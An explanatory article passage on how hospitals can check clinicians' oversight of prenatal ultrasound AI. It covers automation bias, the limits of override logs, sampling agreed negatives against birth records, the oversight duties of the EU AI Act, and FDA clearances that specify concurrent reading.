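Jabbour and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When the software abstained, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without it. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had not used such software. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, which could account for the difference. Brief instruction did not prevent the increase in missed treatments. Everyone in the abstention group had to tick a box confirming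 that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The order of the practice cases could also matter. A sonographer could use a new product for months before meeting a serious error, and this early run of correct results may lead her to trust it too much, as happened with the simulated product in Dratsch's mammography experiment. Showing her some errors on the first day might prevent this. Too many errors could teach her to reject correct alerts, so a fair test of the training would need to measure both correct and wrongful overrides, on scans not used for practice.

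### What an override log leaves out

Software can easily log each time a clinician disagrees with it, but the log doesn't show whether the clinician was right, so it isn't enough to establish that supervision is safe. If sonographers rejected 200 of 250 alerts, they may have correctly dismissed 200 false alarms, or they may have dismissed 195 false alarms and five heart defects. To find out, the department has to link each scan to a specialist's examination or the diagnosis after birth. Rejected alerts need this follow-up too, because a fetus that nobody referred will not have had a specialist's examination.

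When the software and the sonographer both miss a heart defect, there is no override for the log to record. To find these cases, a department has to check scans on which the two agreed.

A small random sample isn't enough to estimate how many defects were missed. If experts reviewed 500 agreed negatives and found no defects, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 60 per 10,000 scans. That is more than the 50 serious heart defects expected in the earlier example of 10,000 scans. Birth records are therefore essential for counting misses. The sample can show how often a view was missing or too poor to judge, including in scans of healthy fetuses that no later diagnosis would flag.

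Reviewers can make the sample more informative by including more scans with scores just below the alert threshold. For example, they might check all of those and 1 in 20 of the rest, then count each defect found in the second group as 20 when they estimate the total. This works only if the software stores its score for every scan, not just for those that triggered an alert.

The log should also store results for scans on which the clinician never opened the software. In the German mammography study by Eisemann and colleagues, some radiologists read all examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly because a consensus conference could easily display everyone's annotations only if they had all used the same viewer. A log from the AI viewer alone would have contained an unusually large share of easy cases and overstated agreement.

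### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of this bias, and disregard or override the output. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements, including these, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety approval, such as most diagnostic medical devices.

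The tick-box result in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that making clinicians aware of automation bias does not ensure that they will catch errors. According to the review of fetal plane classification, software with an error rate below 1% at 80% coverage could satisfy the Act's oversight requirement in practice. That seems too optimistic, because the error rate covers only the images the software answers, and oversight also depends on what clinicians do with the other 20%. Of the 12 studies in the review that concerned an approved device, only four published the calibration and abstention results needed to judge the device's intended use.

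The FDA has cleared prenatal products such as Sonio Suspect and BrightHeart's software as aids, which leaves the interpretation to the physician. BrightHeart's clearance specifies concurrent reading, in which the physician sees the software's results while interpreting the exam. A hospital might catch more errors if it hid the results until the physician had recorded a judgment, but it would be using the software differently from the way the company tested it.
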